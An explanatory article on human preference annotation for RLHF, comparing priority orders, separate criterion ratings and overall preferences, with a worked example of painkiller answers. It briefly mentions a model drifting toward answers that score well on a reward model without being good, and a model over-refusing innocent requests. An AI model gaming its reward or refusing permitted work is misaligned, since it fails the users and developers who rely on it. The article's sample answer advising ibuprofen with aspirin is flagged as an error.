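# Designing human preference annotation when evaluation criteria conflict

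## What preference labels are and how criteria come to conflict

In human preference annotation, people judge the outputs of a generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, and its developers use those judgements to train or test the model. The people are called annotators, and each judgement is a label. In a typical task, an annotator reads a question with two answers and chooses the better answer. Developers use these labels for qualities that software cannot check, such as which of two explanations is clearer. Paid annotation is still in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the workers who help improve the company's models.

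Judging one output "better" than another usually combines several criteria. A criterion is one quality on which annotators judge an output, such as truthfulness, helpfulness or, for a picture, fidelity to the prompt. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed the public documentation of six model families from five companies and found the same three criteria behind all of them: helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. It also found that the developers rarely specify which criterion should take priority when they conflict. Conflicts are easy to produce, because two outputs form a conflict pair whenever each is better on a different criterion. A person or a system must then choose the winner before training can continue.

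### From labels to a trained model

Preference labels are most often used for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides the simplest form of RLHF into four steps. First, annotators rank a model's outputs by some criteria. Where several annotators judged the same output, the developers then merge their judgements, for example by majority. Next, the developers train a reward model on the merged labels. Finally, they use the reward model's scores to adjust the generative model.

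A reward model takes a prompt and an output and returns a number. In the usual construction, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail, it is a language model with a small extra layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the answer into one score. Developers need it because the last step uses up far more judgements than people could supply. The generative model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, an algorithm shifts the generative model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely, and this repeats over thousands of batches or more. In symbols, the training maximises

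$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right),$$

where *r(x, y)* is the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x*, π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of it from before. The KL term measures how far the two have drifted apart, and λ sets the price of drifting. The price is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for the annotators, and a generative model that moves far enough away can end up producing text that scores well without being good. Image generators allow the same procedure, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) shows. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and adjust the generative model on the labels themselves, but they need the same labels.

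Some developers don't collect new preference labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, used no new annotations and took all its rewards from a reward model that others had released. Any team that uses such a reward model inherits whatever rule decided the labels for pairs where the criteria conflicted, whether or not the team knows what the rule was.

### Comparisons, rankings and ratings

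A comparison is a judgement between two outputs for the same prompt. It may record only which output is preferred, or also how strongly, on a scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". A ranking puts three or more outputs in order. Developers normally split it into comparisons, so a ranking of three outputs gives three comparisons and a ranking of nine gives 36. A rating is a score for one output on its own, such as 4 out of 5.

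Annotators usually give ratings, and often graded comparisons too, on a Likert scale, which is a short series of ordered levels. Scales with five or seven levels are common. An odd number of levels includes a neutral midpoint, while an even number forces the annotator to choose a side, according to the guidelines in *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*. Some early RLHF work used eight levels for comparisons, which ruled out ties. The levels are ordered but not necessarily evenly spaced, so an annotator who moves an answer from 1 to 2 may not see the same improvement as one who moves it from 4 to 5.

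None of these formats yields ground truth the way an answer key does. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data as judgements that people make under instructions, in a cultural context and often under time pressure, and adds that two reasonable annotators may disagree. The label therefore depends partly on how the task is worded.

### What each training loss keeps and discards

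Training a reward model means lowering a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's scores fit the labels. Comparisons and ratings require different losses.

For comparisons the standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that every output has a score and that the probability of preferring one output to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

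$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Adding 100 to every score would change nothing. If *y_c* is the answer that the annotator chose and *y_r* the one that the annotator rejected, the loss for that comparison is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

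The loss is about 0.13 when the reward model scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 when it scores the chosen answer two points below. In the second case, training pushes the two scores toward the reverse order.

Minimising this loss matches the predicted win rates to the observed ones, so the scores reflect which answer people choose and, over many choices, how consistently they choose it. If three in four annotators prefer one answer to another, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln 3, or about 1.1. That gap reflects how often annotators agree on the better answer, not necessarily how much better they think it is.

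A preference label records which of two answers an annotator chose, but not how good either answer was or why the annotator chose it. Choosing the less bad of two poor answers produces the same label as choosing the better of two good ones, and a win on truthfulness is recorded the same way as a win on helpfulness. Developers could preserve the strength of a preference by training the reward model to leave a larger score gap where the annotator reported a clearer preference. Meta did this for Llama 2, but Lambert reports that it dropped the extra term for Llama 3 after the gains shrank with scale. Most developers reduce graded comparisons to chosen and rejected.

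Ratings allow a more direct approach. A regression reward model predicts the ratings themselves, one for each criterion, and its loss is the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(\hat{r}_k(x,y) - s_k\big)^2,$$

where *s_k* is the annotator's rating on criterion *k* and *r̂_k* the model's prediction. If the annotator gave 5 for truthfulness and 1 for helpfulness and the model predicts 4 and 2, the loss is 1 + 1 = 2. This keeps what Bradley–Terry throws away, namely the level of each answer and the criterion on which it did well or badly.

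Training a reward model to predict Likert ratings with squared error has several drawbacks. Squared error treats the steps of the Likert scale as equally wide, which nobody has established. It also averages over disagreement. If half the annotators give an answer 1 and half give it 5, the best prediction is 3, a rating that none of them chose. Two answers that both received a 4 look equally good, even if every annotator would have preferred the same one in a side-by-side comparison. Finally, the model returns a score for each criterion, but reinforcement learning needs a single reward, so the developers still have to pick a combination rule, a formula that turns the criterion scores into one number.

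Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, note that good human ratings on several criteria are harder to collect at scale than pairs of chosen and rejected answers. They train one network with both Bradley–Terry and multi-objective losses to get more use out of the scarce ratings. According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, it is more common to train on the pairs and keep any ratings separate.

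### Three answers about painkillers

Suppose someone with a headache asks a chatbot whether they can take aspirin and paracetamol together. They can. According to the NHS's *Cautions with other medicines*, from Britain's National Health Service, aspirin is safe with paracetamol or codeine, but people should not combine it with ibuprofen without talking to a doctor, because the two drugs belong to the same group and together may cause more side effects, such as stomach ache. The chatbot produces three answers:

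- *Answer A* is a single sentence to the effect that some painkillers mix and others do not, so it is best to read the leaflet. All of it is true, and it is nearly useless.
- In *answer B* the chatbot confirms that the combination is safe and briefly explains why. It then adds that aspirin does not go with codeine, which is wrong, though wrong on the cautious side.
- In *answer C* it confirms the combination, explains what each drug does, covers food and timing, and lists the signs that call for a doctor. It also recommends adding ibuprofen if the pain persists, and this is a real error.

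An annotator scores all three from 1 to 5 on two criteria.

| Answer | Truthfulness | Helpfulness | Equal-weight sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Any two of these answers form a conflict pair. A strict priority rule, which decides by truthfulness and uses helpfulness only to break ties, ranks them A, B, C. Adding the two scores with equal weight reverses the ranking to C, B, A, even though the annotator's opinions of the answers haven't changed. A reward model that fits the first ranking will steer the chatbot towards true but uninformative answers, while one that fits the second will steer it towards detailed answers that contain a dangerous tip.

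No weighted sum of these scores makes B the sole winner. If truthfulness counts double, all three answers total 11. A wins if truthfulness has any heavier weight, and C wins if it has any lighter one. Yet many sensible people would pick B, which answers the question and contains nothing that could hurt anyone.

Whether C deserves its 5 for helpfulness, given that its advice could harm the reader, depends on how "helpful" is defined. *PLLuM* (2025), which presents a family of Polish language models, defined helpfulness for its annotators as how fully and usefully a response answered the prompt from the user's point of view, and a user who cannot spot the error may well find C excellent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that annotators can share the same values and still read such a word differently. Suppose an annotator also counts the error against helpfulness and gives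 C a 2. Then B beats C on both criteria, so the two no longer conflict, and the equal-weight order becomes B, A, C. Some conflict pairs therefore arise from how the developers separated two criteria, and a sharper definition would remove them. A and B conflict under either definition, because the more truthful answer contains less.

### Three positions and two choices

Defenders of a priority order want the instructions to rank the criteria so that every annotator settles the same conflict in the same way. Defenders of separate ratings want annotators to score each criterion on its own, and the scores to be combined by a rule that the developers can inspect and change. Defenders of an overall preference want a single judgement of which output is better, because they think a person who sees both outputs can weigh the criteria better than a rule written in advance.

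All three are in use. In the human audit for *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators put correctness first and considered length or fluency only to break ties. Zhang and colleagues trained on ratings for several attributes. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) chose the answer they would prefer to receive.

It is easy to hear this as a dispute about answer formats, comparisons against ratings. It is partly that, but a scheme makes two separate choices. One concerns the form of the annotator's answer. The other concerns the place where conflicts get settled, which can be the instructions, the annotator's head or a later formula. Each place works with either form:

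| Where the conflict is settled | Comparison | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "Choose the more truthful answer; if they tie, the more helpful one." | "Score quality from 1 to 5, but give at most 2 to an answer with a real error." |
| Annotator's head | "Which answer is better overall?" | "How good is this answer overall, from 1 to 7?" |
| Later formula | "Which is more truthful? Which is more helpful?" | "Rate truthfulness from 1 to 5. Rate helpfulness from 1 to 5." |

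The less obvious cells have real examples. Chalkidis reports that OpenAI's annotators for InstructGPT rated each answer's overall quality on a seven-point scale, and that Anthropic collected comparisons for helpfulness and for harmlessness in separate projects and adjusted the balance between them afterwards.

Keeping these choices separate helps in interpreting evidence. If people use five-level scales erratically, that counts against ratings but not against settling conflicts by formula, since the formula could use separate comparisons instead. If a strict priority order rewards empty answers like A, switching from comparisons to ratings will not help while the same order applies.

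The choice of place also determines whose judgement counts. Coyne distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' views to new cases from annotators who have some authority as representatives of the wider population. Suppose the designers put truthfulness first in the painkiller question. An annotator whose job is to extend their views makes a mistake by preferring C to A. But if the annotator represents the public, the designers can't overrule that preference just because they put truthfulness first.

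## Giving annotators a priority order

Designers who want annotators to apply the designers' views must first tell them what those views are. The most direct way is to rank the criteria in the instructions. When criteria conflict on a pair, the annotator then labels it by the higher-ranked criterion, regardless of their own preference.

### Why write the order down

If the instructions don't say how to weigh errors against helpfulness, each annotator decides privately, and forty annotators may weigh them in forty different ways. The reward model then learns from a mixture of these weightings that nobody chose. A written priority order puts the decision in a document that colleagues and outsiders can read and dispute.

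In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem when they built a reward model for pictures. They observed that one person can easily tell which of two pictures they prefer, but a group can hardly agree on criteria across a huge number of comparisons. So they ran a preliminary test, collected the contradictions that kept coming up, and wrote down how to resolve each one. For example, if one picture matches the prompt better but is more toxic, annotators should prefer the less toxic picture.

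A written order also gives developers a standard for judging whether a label is wrong. If the instructions put truthfulness first, the developers can correct an annotator who prefers C to A in the painkiller example. OpenAI chose the annotators for InstructGPT partly by how often their rankings matched those of its own researchers, with a soft cut-off at 75%. Xu and colleagues also tested applicants against researchers and did not hire those with low agreement.

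The method also takes little work. The annotator applies the order in their head and records only the winner, which is all the Bradley–Terry loss needs. Rating two answers on three criteria takes six numbers, and the developers still need a rule for combining them.

Finally, designers may want to rule out some trade-offs between criteria. For example, they may not want an answer's clear, friendly style to make up for a wrong dose, and a priority order with correctness at the top prevents this.

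### Strict orders

A strict priority order can have any number of criteria, and each one decides only if all those above it tie. If *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s_K* are an output's scores from the most important criterion to the least important, then

$$y \succ y' \iff s_k(y) > s_k(y') \ \text{ for the first } k \text{ with } s_k(y) \neq s_k(y').$$

Dictionaries order words the same way, letter by letter, hence the other name, lexicographic order.

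The painkiller answers all differ in truthfulness, so if truthfulness comes first, helpfulness never counts and A wins. The usual complaint about strict orders is that they favour cautious answers such as A. Such answers are common enough to matter. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) tested a web-searching model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, where "I have no comment" counts as truthful but not informative. The best model's answers were true 75% of the time, but both true and informative only 54% of the time. A strict order with truthfulness first would rank each of the true but uninformative answers above any informative answer with a small error.

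But the complaint depends on how finely annotators grade the first criterion, because that determines how often the second one gets a say. Suppose they do not score truthfulness from 1 to 5 but answer a yes-or-no question, and helpfulness breaks the ties:

| First question | Ranking |
|---|---|
| How truthful is the answer, from 1 to 5? | A, B, C |
| Does the answer contain an error? | A, C, B |
| Could the answer hurt the reader? | B, A, C |

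In the last row, A and B both pass, C fails, and B beats A because it is more helpful. A strict order can therefore pick B, which no weighted sum of the two scores could do. The designer has to decide which criterion comes first and how many levels it has. With too many levels, ties become rare, so the lower criteria rarely affect the result.

### Orders with exceptions

The alternative is to keep the fine grading and let a lower criterion decide when the gap on the higher one is small. OpenAI did this in its instructions for the final evaluations of InstructGPT, a language model from 2022. Annotators judged whether outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, and for most tasks they were to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. The more helpful output could still win, but only if three conditions held together:

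- It was much more helpful than the other output.
- It was only slightly less truthful or harmless.
- The task did not seem to belong to a high-stakes domain, such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

For two criteria, let *t* be truthfulness and *h* helpfulness, and let *y* be the more truthful output and *y′* the more helpful one. Outside high-stakes domains, *y′* wins if

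$$t(y) - t(y') \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad h(y') - h(y) \ge \delta,$$

and otherwise *y* wins. Here ε stands for "slightly" and δ for "much more". OpenAI gave no values for either.

The painkiller question asks for medical advice, so the exception does not apply and annotators follow the priority order strictly. They prefer response A, which refers the person with the headache to the leaflet.

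Truthfulness and harmlessness had equal top priority, so the order alone did not settle conflicts between them. When outputs were similarly helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, OpenAI told annotators to give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the user, or to mark a tie if the task gave no clear answer. For borderline cases, it told them to ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them.

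A year later, Xu and colleagues gave their annotators instructions that follow OpenAI's almost clause by clause. They ranked fidelity, meaning that objects look as they should (two legs for Spider-Man, one horn for a unicorn), and harmlessness above the match between picture and prompt. They also kept the exception, so a picture that clearly matched the prompt better could win if it fell only slightly short on the other criteria and the flaw did not touch a "sensitive area", such as the human body. This restriction mattered because malformed bodies were by far the most common defect, with an average frequency of 21%. Xu and colleagues also adapted OpenAI's question for borderline cases, asking annotators which picture they would prefer to receive from an AI painter.

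Xu and colleagues also had annotators rate each picture from 1 to 7 for overall quality, match to the prompt and fidelity before sorting the four to nine pictures for each prompt into five ranked slots. Their software rejected any ranking that contradicted the ratings. In a conflict pair, no ranking can agree with both the fidelity rating and the prompt rating, so this check presumably relied on the overall rating. It would catch slips and careless sorting but not a misapplied priority order, because the same misjudgement would already be in the overall rating.

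### A priority order on top of separate judgements

Nakano and colleagues used a more elaborate procedure. To compare two answers, an annotator read the question, read the first answer with its references, rated how trustworthy the references were, and marked each claim for how well it was supported and how relevant it was. After doing the same for the second answer, the annotator compared the two on unsupported information, irrelevant information, usefulness and coherence. The last step was a verdict on overall usefulness. For this verdict annotators were to use their best judgement but to consider five criteria, roughly in descending order of priority:

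1. whether the answer contains unsupported information
2. whether it answers the core question
3. whether it offers additional helpful information
4. how coherent it is, and whether it has citation errors
5. how much irrelevant information it contains, which could move up in extreme cases.

The first criterion is deliberately support rather than truth, because researching every claim would have been difficult and subjective. Annotators checked only whether a claim had a reliable reference or was common knowledge. The top criterion in an order settles most of the conflicts, so it helps if annotators can judge it. Even with this simpler check, comparisons took about ten minutes on average.

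Nakano and colleagues trained the reward model only on the final verdict, and even merged "much better" with "better". They did try adding an auxiliary loss, an extra training term that makes the model predict some of the other labels as well as the verdict. Learning to predict, say, how well an answer is supported was meant to make the model better at predicting the verdict. The added term did not significantly improve the reward model's accuracy on comparisons held back for validation.

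This result gives defenders of a priority order some evidence that one label suffices, because it suggests the verdict already contained whatever the model could use from the intermediate steps. But the extra labels may have been sparse, since for most of the project annotators had to complete every step in just 10% of comparisons and could skip all but the verdict in the rest. The final reward models also had only about 16,000 comparisons to learn from. More importantly, the test measured how well the model predicted verdicts that annotators had reached under this particular order, not whether the separate labels would be useful to someone who wanted to combine them differently. Nakano and colleagues still called the idea promising.

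The steps may have helped even though their labels went unused. An annotator who has just marked three claims as unsupported is less likely to overlook them in the verdict. Nakano and colleagues designed the procedure to make comparisons less ambiguous. They argued that detailed instructions give more consistent results than minimal ones, but they did not compare the two on the same answers.

### Priority orders since 2025

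Those instructions are three to five years old and were written for models that are now obsolete. More recent priority orders tend to be shorter and stricter. For example, the human audit in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* used style only as a tie-breaker. Annotators compared answers to reasoning questions, some of which came with misleading hints, and how an answer handled the hint also took priority over style. Annotators could see the reference answer and could declare a tie or mark both answers as bad. They did one or the other for about 45% of the 1,500 pairs.

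That audit also shows where a strict order works well. The annotators' choices matched an automatic scorer's in at least 97% of pairs when they judged single answers to a single version of a question, but in 88% when they compared two systems across several versions at once. When annotators can see a reference answer, correctness is nearly a yes-or-no matter and they have little to weigh, but this is true of few open-ended questions.

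Recent work on images and video uses priority orders within a single criterion, faithfulness to the prompt. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *TIT-Score*, had 15 annotators compare images generated from prompts averaging more than 250 words. These prompts may contain dozens of details, and no image gets them all right. Annotators first checked the main subjects, the setting and the key actions. They considered positions, the logic of the scene, style and mood only if these were right. In one pair, the prompt described a child studying a map on an old trunk, and the losing image did not have the map on the trunk. Annotators could call a tie. An image won if it received at least ten of the 15 votes, or if at least eight annotators chose a side and at least three-quarters of them chose that image. A similar rule covered ties, and three experts decided the remaining pairs.

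In *WorldJen*, Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits (2026) told annotators comparing videos to judge faithfulness to the prompt, not visual polish. Annotators used a decision tree that put the core action and its physics first, then the characters, then the background. Seven annotators made 2,696 judgements on 750 pairs of videos and agreed with one another 66.9% of the time on average. So even with a short priority order and a decision tree, annotators can still disagree often when the first criterion is something like whether a movement looks physically right.

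All three of these orders were used to evaluate models. Practice is more mixed for training data. In *Example RLHF guidelines*, a template the data vendor Mercor offers clients, annotators rank outputs on helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order, and explain any trade-offs in writing. This reverses the order of OpenAI's final evaluations. The instructions for *HPSv3* (2025), a reward model for images, contain no order. Annotators were to weigh detail, artistry, aesthetics and other qualities together and choose the picture they preferred.

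AI annotators also receive priority orders. *SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave three language models a strict order of safety, factuality, instruction-following, reasoning, helpfulness and style. The models used it to name the most important difference in pairs that already had a winner, so a pair that differed a little in safety and a lot in helpfulness counted as a safety pair. Because the order is applied after labelling, this approach belongs with the methods for combining labels.

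### How much is "slightly"?

Critics of orders with exceptions point to their vocabulary. "Slightly", "much more" and "most tasks" have no definition in OpenAI's instructions, and the outcome can depend entirely on how an annotator reads them. Set the medical subject of the painkiller question aside, so that the exception is open, and take the scores from 1 to 5 as given. Four reasonable readings then produce four different sets of winners:

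| Largest truthfulness gap that counts as "slightly" | Smallest helpfulness lead that counts as "much more" | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2 points | B | C | A |
| 1 point | 3 points | A | B | A |
| 2 points | 2 points | B | C | C |
| 2 points | 3 points | A | B | C |

The second reading gives the strict order A, B, C, and the third gives C, B, A, so two annotators could follow the same instructions faithfully and disagree about every pair. The other two readings give cyclic preferences, which no single reward score can reproduce.

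In this table, B trails A by one point on truthfulness and leads it by two on helpfulness, and C differs from B in the same way. Any rule based only on these gaps must treat the two pairs alike, so B never wins both of its comparisons.

Annotators, however, do not have to count points. B's error is merely overcautious, while C's could harm the reader. An annotator can fairly call the first error slight and the second serious, and then B beats both A and C. The best reply to the critics is that a vague word lets annotators consider the kind of error, which a fixed threshold would ignore. Designers can also reduce the vagueness with examples, as Xu and colleagues did by adding three worked trade-offs with pictures. The vague words matter only for pairs that come near the exception, so they don't affect a choice between an answer that is true and useful and one that is false and dangerous.

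However, if a priority order has exceptions, the instructions settle only the easy conflicts, and annotators must still judge the hard ones. An annotator who calls B's error slight is weighing truthfulness against helpfulness, which the order was supposed to make unnecessary. OpenAI's question for borderline cases, "Which output would you rather receive?", effectively measures overall preference.

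Measured agreement fits this description, although none of the figures isolates the effect of the priority order. *WebGPT* annotators agreed with one another 73% of the time, counting a tie against a non-tie as half an agreement. *ImageReward* annotators agreed about 65% of the time, and the researchers agreed among themselves only 71% of the time. If the people responsible for the instructions disagree on more than a quarter of the pairs, better annotator training is unlikely to remove the disagreement.

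### Training by one order, testing by another

OpenAI used the order described above only for the final evaluations of InstructGPT. For labelling the training data, it told annotators to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. Read strictly, the training order ranks the painkiller answers C, B, A, while the evaluation order, whose exception does not apply to medical advice, ranks them A, B, C. The reward model would therefore learn to favour C, the answer that evaluators would rank last.

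OpenAI did not put truthfulness and harmlessness first in training because a model trained that way would have to refuse some requests, and it might overgeneralise and refuse innocent ones. Applications also differ in how much risk they can tolerate, so OpenAI wanted refusals to be adjustable when the model is in use, not fixed by the labels. One can accept these reasons and still see the mismatch between training and evaluation as a drawback, since the model was evaluated against a standard that came second in its training labels.

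Nakano and colleagues changed their instructions between two evaluations for a different reason. When they compared their model's answers with the highest-voted answers on Reddit, they worried that their detailed criteria might not match what real users want. So they hired new contractors who had never seen the detailed instructions and asked them only which answer was more accurate, which was easier to follow and which was more useful overall. These contractors preferred the model's answers 69% of the time. In a separate comparison with answers by human demonstrators, annotators using the detailed instructions preferred the model's answers 56% of the time. The effect of the instructions can't be inferred from the gap between these figures, because the model was compared with different answers each time. Nakano and colleagues gave more weight to the comparison with demonstrators, partly because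 minimal instructions make it harder to know which criteria decided the outcome.

Mismatches like OpenAI's come to light only because somebody wrote down both priority orders. If annotators had given overall preferences in both rounds, their private trade-offs could have shifted just as far without anyone noticing. But developers who change the order still have to have the pairs relabelled, because the labels do not show which criterion decided each pair.

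## Rating each criterion separately

When annotators score each criterion without weighing it against the others, developers can later change how much each criterion counts without having the answers relabelled. If they decide that truthfulness should count for more, they can change the formula that combines the scores and recompute the winners.

### Why ask narrower questions

Two annotators should agree more often on whether an answer contains financial advice than on which answer is better. They have much less to decide about financial advice, because they don't first have to settle what "better" means.

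Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* while training Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot. Raters judged 1,078 dialogues against one general rule forbidding harmful statements and against a list of specific rules, such as a ban on threats. On a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.37 for the general rule and 0.53 for whether the chatbot had broken any of the specific rules. Even 0.53 is modest, but the dialogues were the same, so the wording of the question probably explains the difference.

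Models also seem to learn more from narrow labels. Glaese and colleagues trained one classifier to predict violations rule by rule and another to predict only whether a dialogue broke any rule. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the rule-by-rule classifier scored 0.85 and the any-rule classifier scored 0.77. With half the training data, the rule-by-rule classifier still reached 0.81. The experiment used only 538 dialogues, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

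Ratings also record how much better one output is than another, which choosing a winner does not. Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026) train *Z-Reward*, a reward model for images, to match the annotated gap between two ratings instead of using the Bradley–Terry loss. That loss only requires the winner to score higher than the loser, so training can keep widening the margin even when both images deserve about a 4.

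Finally, separate ratings can be reused for purposes that nobody planned when collecting them. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) took more than 10,000 prompts with rated responses from an existing dataset, HelpSteer2, and used the ratings to define many targets for steering a model. A dataset of overall preferences offers only one target, which is whatever its annotators preferred.

### The HelpSteer datasets

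HelpSteer2 is one of a family of datasets from the chip maker NVIDIA. For the first, *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) hired about 200 contractors in the United States to rate 37,120 responses on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each attribute was rated from 0 to 4, and the guidelines defined every level. For example, a response could score 3 for correctness if it missed a small amount of information but contained nothing misleading. Before they started, contractors took a course and a test with 35 sample responses. They rated each response independently of the others for the same prompt.

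Complexity and verbosity are unusual criteria because more of them is not necessarily better. Wang and colleagues included them partly because models trained on overall verdicts often learn to treat longer answers as better. If verbosity is rated separately, a model can learn to distinguish length from quality, and users can choose the length they want. Wang and colleagues trained a language model on responses tagged with their ratings, and its average response grew from 422 to 1,125 characters as they requested more verbosity.

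Only their definitions separate the five attributes, and some of the definitions overlap. A fully correct response must be true and also cover "everything required in the instruction". Answer A in the painkiller example is entirely true, but it could not get full marks for correctness because it leaves out what the person asked. Helpfulness means how useful the response is overall, which is close to an overall preference. The correlation between helpfulness and correctness was 0.85 in the first dataset and 0.94 in the second, where correctness alone accounts for 89% of the variation in helpfulness. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to better models, because the facts matter more once nearly every response is coherent. That may explain the rise, but the overlapping definitions probably help explain why the correlation was already high in the first dataset.

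*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used a much more demanding procedure for the second dataset. At least three annotators, from a pool of about 1,000, rated each response. They rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, so that a much better response would get a much higher score. In the first round, agreement beyond chance was 0.47 for helpfulness and only 0.17 for coherence. Clearer guidelines, human review and the removal of unreliable annotators raised these figures to 0.71 and 0.39, and a last round of filtering raised them to 0.79 and 0.43. But Wang and colleagues also kept only the three most similar annotations for each response and dropped responses on which the helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points. About half of all annotations were excluded, so the final agreement figures are partly a result of the filtering. Wang and colleagues then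 trained one regression reward model on the remaining ratings, with one output for each of the five attributes.

The HelpSteer family has since moved away from separate ratings. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), more than 6,400 annotators gave one overall preference per pair, on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better", and explained it in one or two sentences. The related *HelpSteer3* (2025) collects written feedback and edited responses. A written reason can preserve much of what the five ratings recorded, and sometimes more, but developers can't reweight it as they can a number.

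### Keeping one criterion out of another

Leakage between criteria leads to double counting. If an annotator lowers C's truthfulness score for the ibuprofen advice and then lowers its helpfulness score for the same reason, any sum of the two scores counts the error twice. The developers can't undo this by changing the weights, since they don't know how much of the helpfulness score reflects truthfulness.

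One remedy is to tell raters what to ignore. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which deals with chatbots that can see images, has raters score helpfulness from 0 to 3 and harmlessness from −3 to 3. It tells them to disregard safety when scoring helpfulness, so a detailed, well-structured response gets a high helpfulness score even if it is dangerous, while a refusal without explanation gets 0. Under these instructions, C would keep its high helpfulness score, and the ibuprofen advice would lower only its harmlessness score.

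The instructions come from the prompt that Ji and colleagues gave to a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to evaluate their chatbots. They also cite findings that GPT-4o labels data as accurately as people do, which suggests that the model labelled the training pairs too. It is unclear whether people can set safety aside so cleanly.

The helpfulness score leaves out safety, but the harmlessness score still includes thoroughness, which is part of being helpful. A bare refusal gets 0 for harmlessness as well, even though it harms nobody, and a response needs detailed, well-argued reasons against the harmful act to reach 2 or 3. Ji and colleagues then train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for safety, and maximise the reward while keeping the cost under a limit.

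For Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues collected ratings through two separate tasks. In one, raters read an unfinished dialogue and picked the best of several continuations. In the other, participants each received a single rule, tried to talk the chatbot into breaking it, and then marked whether it had. There were 23 rules, each short enough to understand on its own. The researchers used the picks to train a preference model and the marks to train a rule model, which takes a dialogue and a rule and returns the probability that the chatbot broke the rule. Sparrow therefore combines separate labels for the rules with an overall preference for everything else.

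Separate tasks keep the rules out of the preference labels, but they may separate them too much. Many of the people who picked continuations had never done the rule task, so they may have unknowingly chosen responses that broke the rules. Glaese and colleagues list this as one likely reason why training did not reduce violations of some rules, including those against medical advice and stereotypes. When they trained a version on the preference model alone, people liked its responses far more often than the original chatbot's, but it also broke more rules.

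### Checklists and anchor images

Even when the boundaries between criteria are clear, one annotator's 4 may be another's 3, and the same annotator may be stricter on Friday than on Monday.

In *VisionReward*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by replacing the scale with a checklist. They described several levels of quality for each narrow aspect of a picture or video, such as how steady the camera is, and split the levels into yes-or-no questions. There are 61 questions for an image and 64 for a video. The annotators who answered them were trained with the help of a specialist company and had more than ten examples for each kind of judgement. Questions this narrow leave little room for leakage, since there is no obvious reason for a pretty colour scheme to affect an answer about whether the camera is steady.

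Annotators gave consistent answers about 89% of the time, but much of that agreement could be chance if most questions usually get the same answer. Two annotators who each say yes at random 90% of the time will agree on about 82% of the questions without looking at the picture. Xu and colleagues don't report how uneven the answers to each question were, but they did have to balance the yes and no answers before training.

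For *Z-Reward*, Jin and colleagues kept the scale and defined its levels with examples. Annotators score images on four criteria: match to the prompt, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. A written rubric for each criterion describes five levels and explains how different kinds of error affect the score, so annotators do not have to decide for themselves what counts as "minor" or "major". Each level also has 15 to 20 example images, and annotators look for the closest match. The separate rubrics and examples also keep the four criteria distinct.

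The annotators first score each image by itself. They then compare images that have the same prompt and the same score, and move one up or down by half a point if they can see a difference. This gives nine possible scores, from 1 to 5 in half-points. Quality controllers check the results, and only annotators whose audited accuracy is high enough contribute to the training data.

Jin and colleagues point out a weakness in this solution. With four criteria, five levels and at least 15 images for each level, the document contains at least 300 images, too many to show a reward model every time it scores a picture. The reward model also receives one image at a time, while the annotators could compare several. It therefore has to learn the standard from the scores alone, whereas the annotators could look it up.

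### Comparing outputs criterion by criterion

Annotators can also label criteria separately by comparing two outputs once for each criterion, rather than rating each output. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, built a dataset of 918,315 image pairs this way. Three annotators judged each pair on aesthetics, detail and match to the prompt, and also gave an overall assessment. In one pair where the criteria conflict, the prompt asks for a boatman rowing two boats on the Grand Canal in Venice. One image is prettier, but the other follows the prompt more closely.

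The annotators rated both images from 1 to 5 on every criterion. Zhang and colleagues then reduced each pair of ratings to a win, a loss or a tie, so a 5 against a 1 got the same label as a 4 against a 3. They averaged these labels over the three annotators.

The same reduction turns the painkiller ratings into this:

| Pair | More truthful | More helpful |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B |
| B and C | B | C |
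| A and C | A | C |

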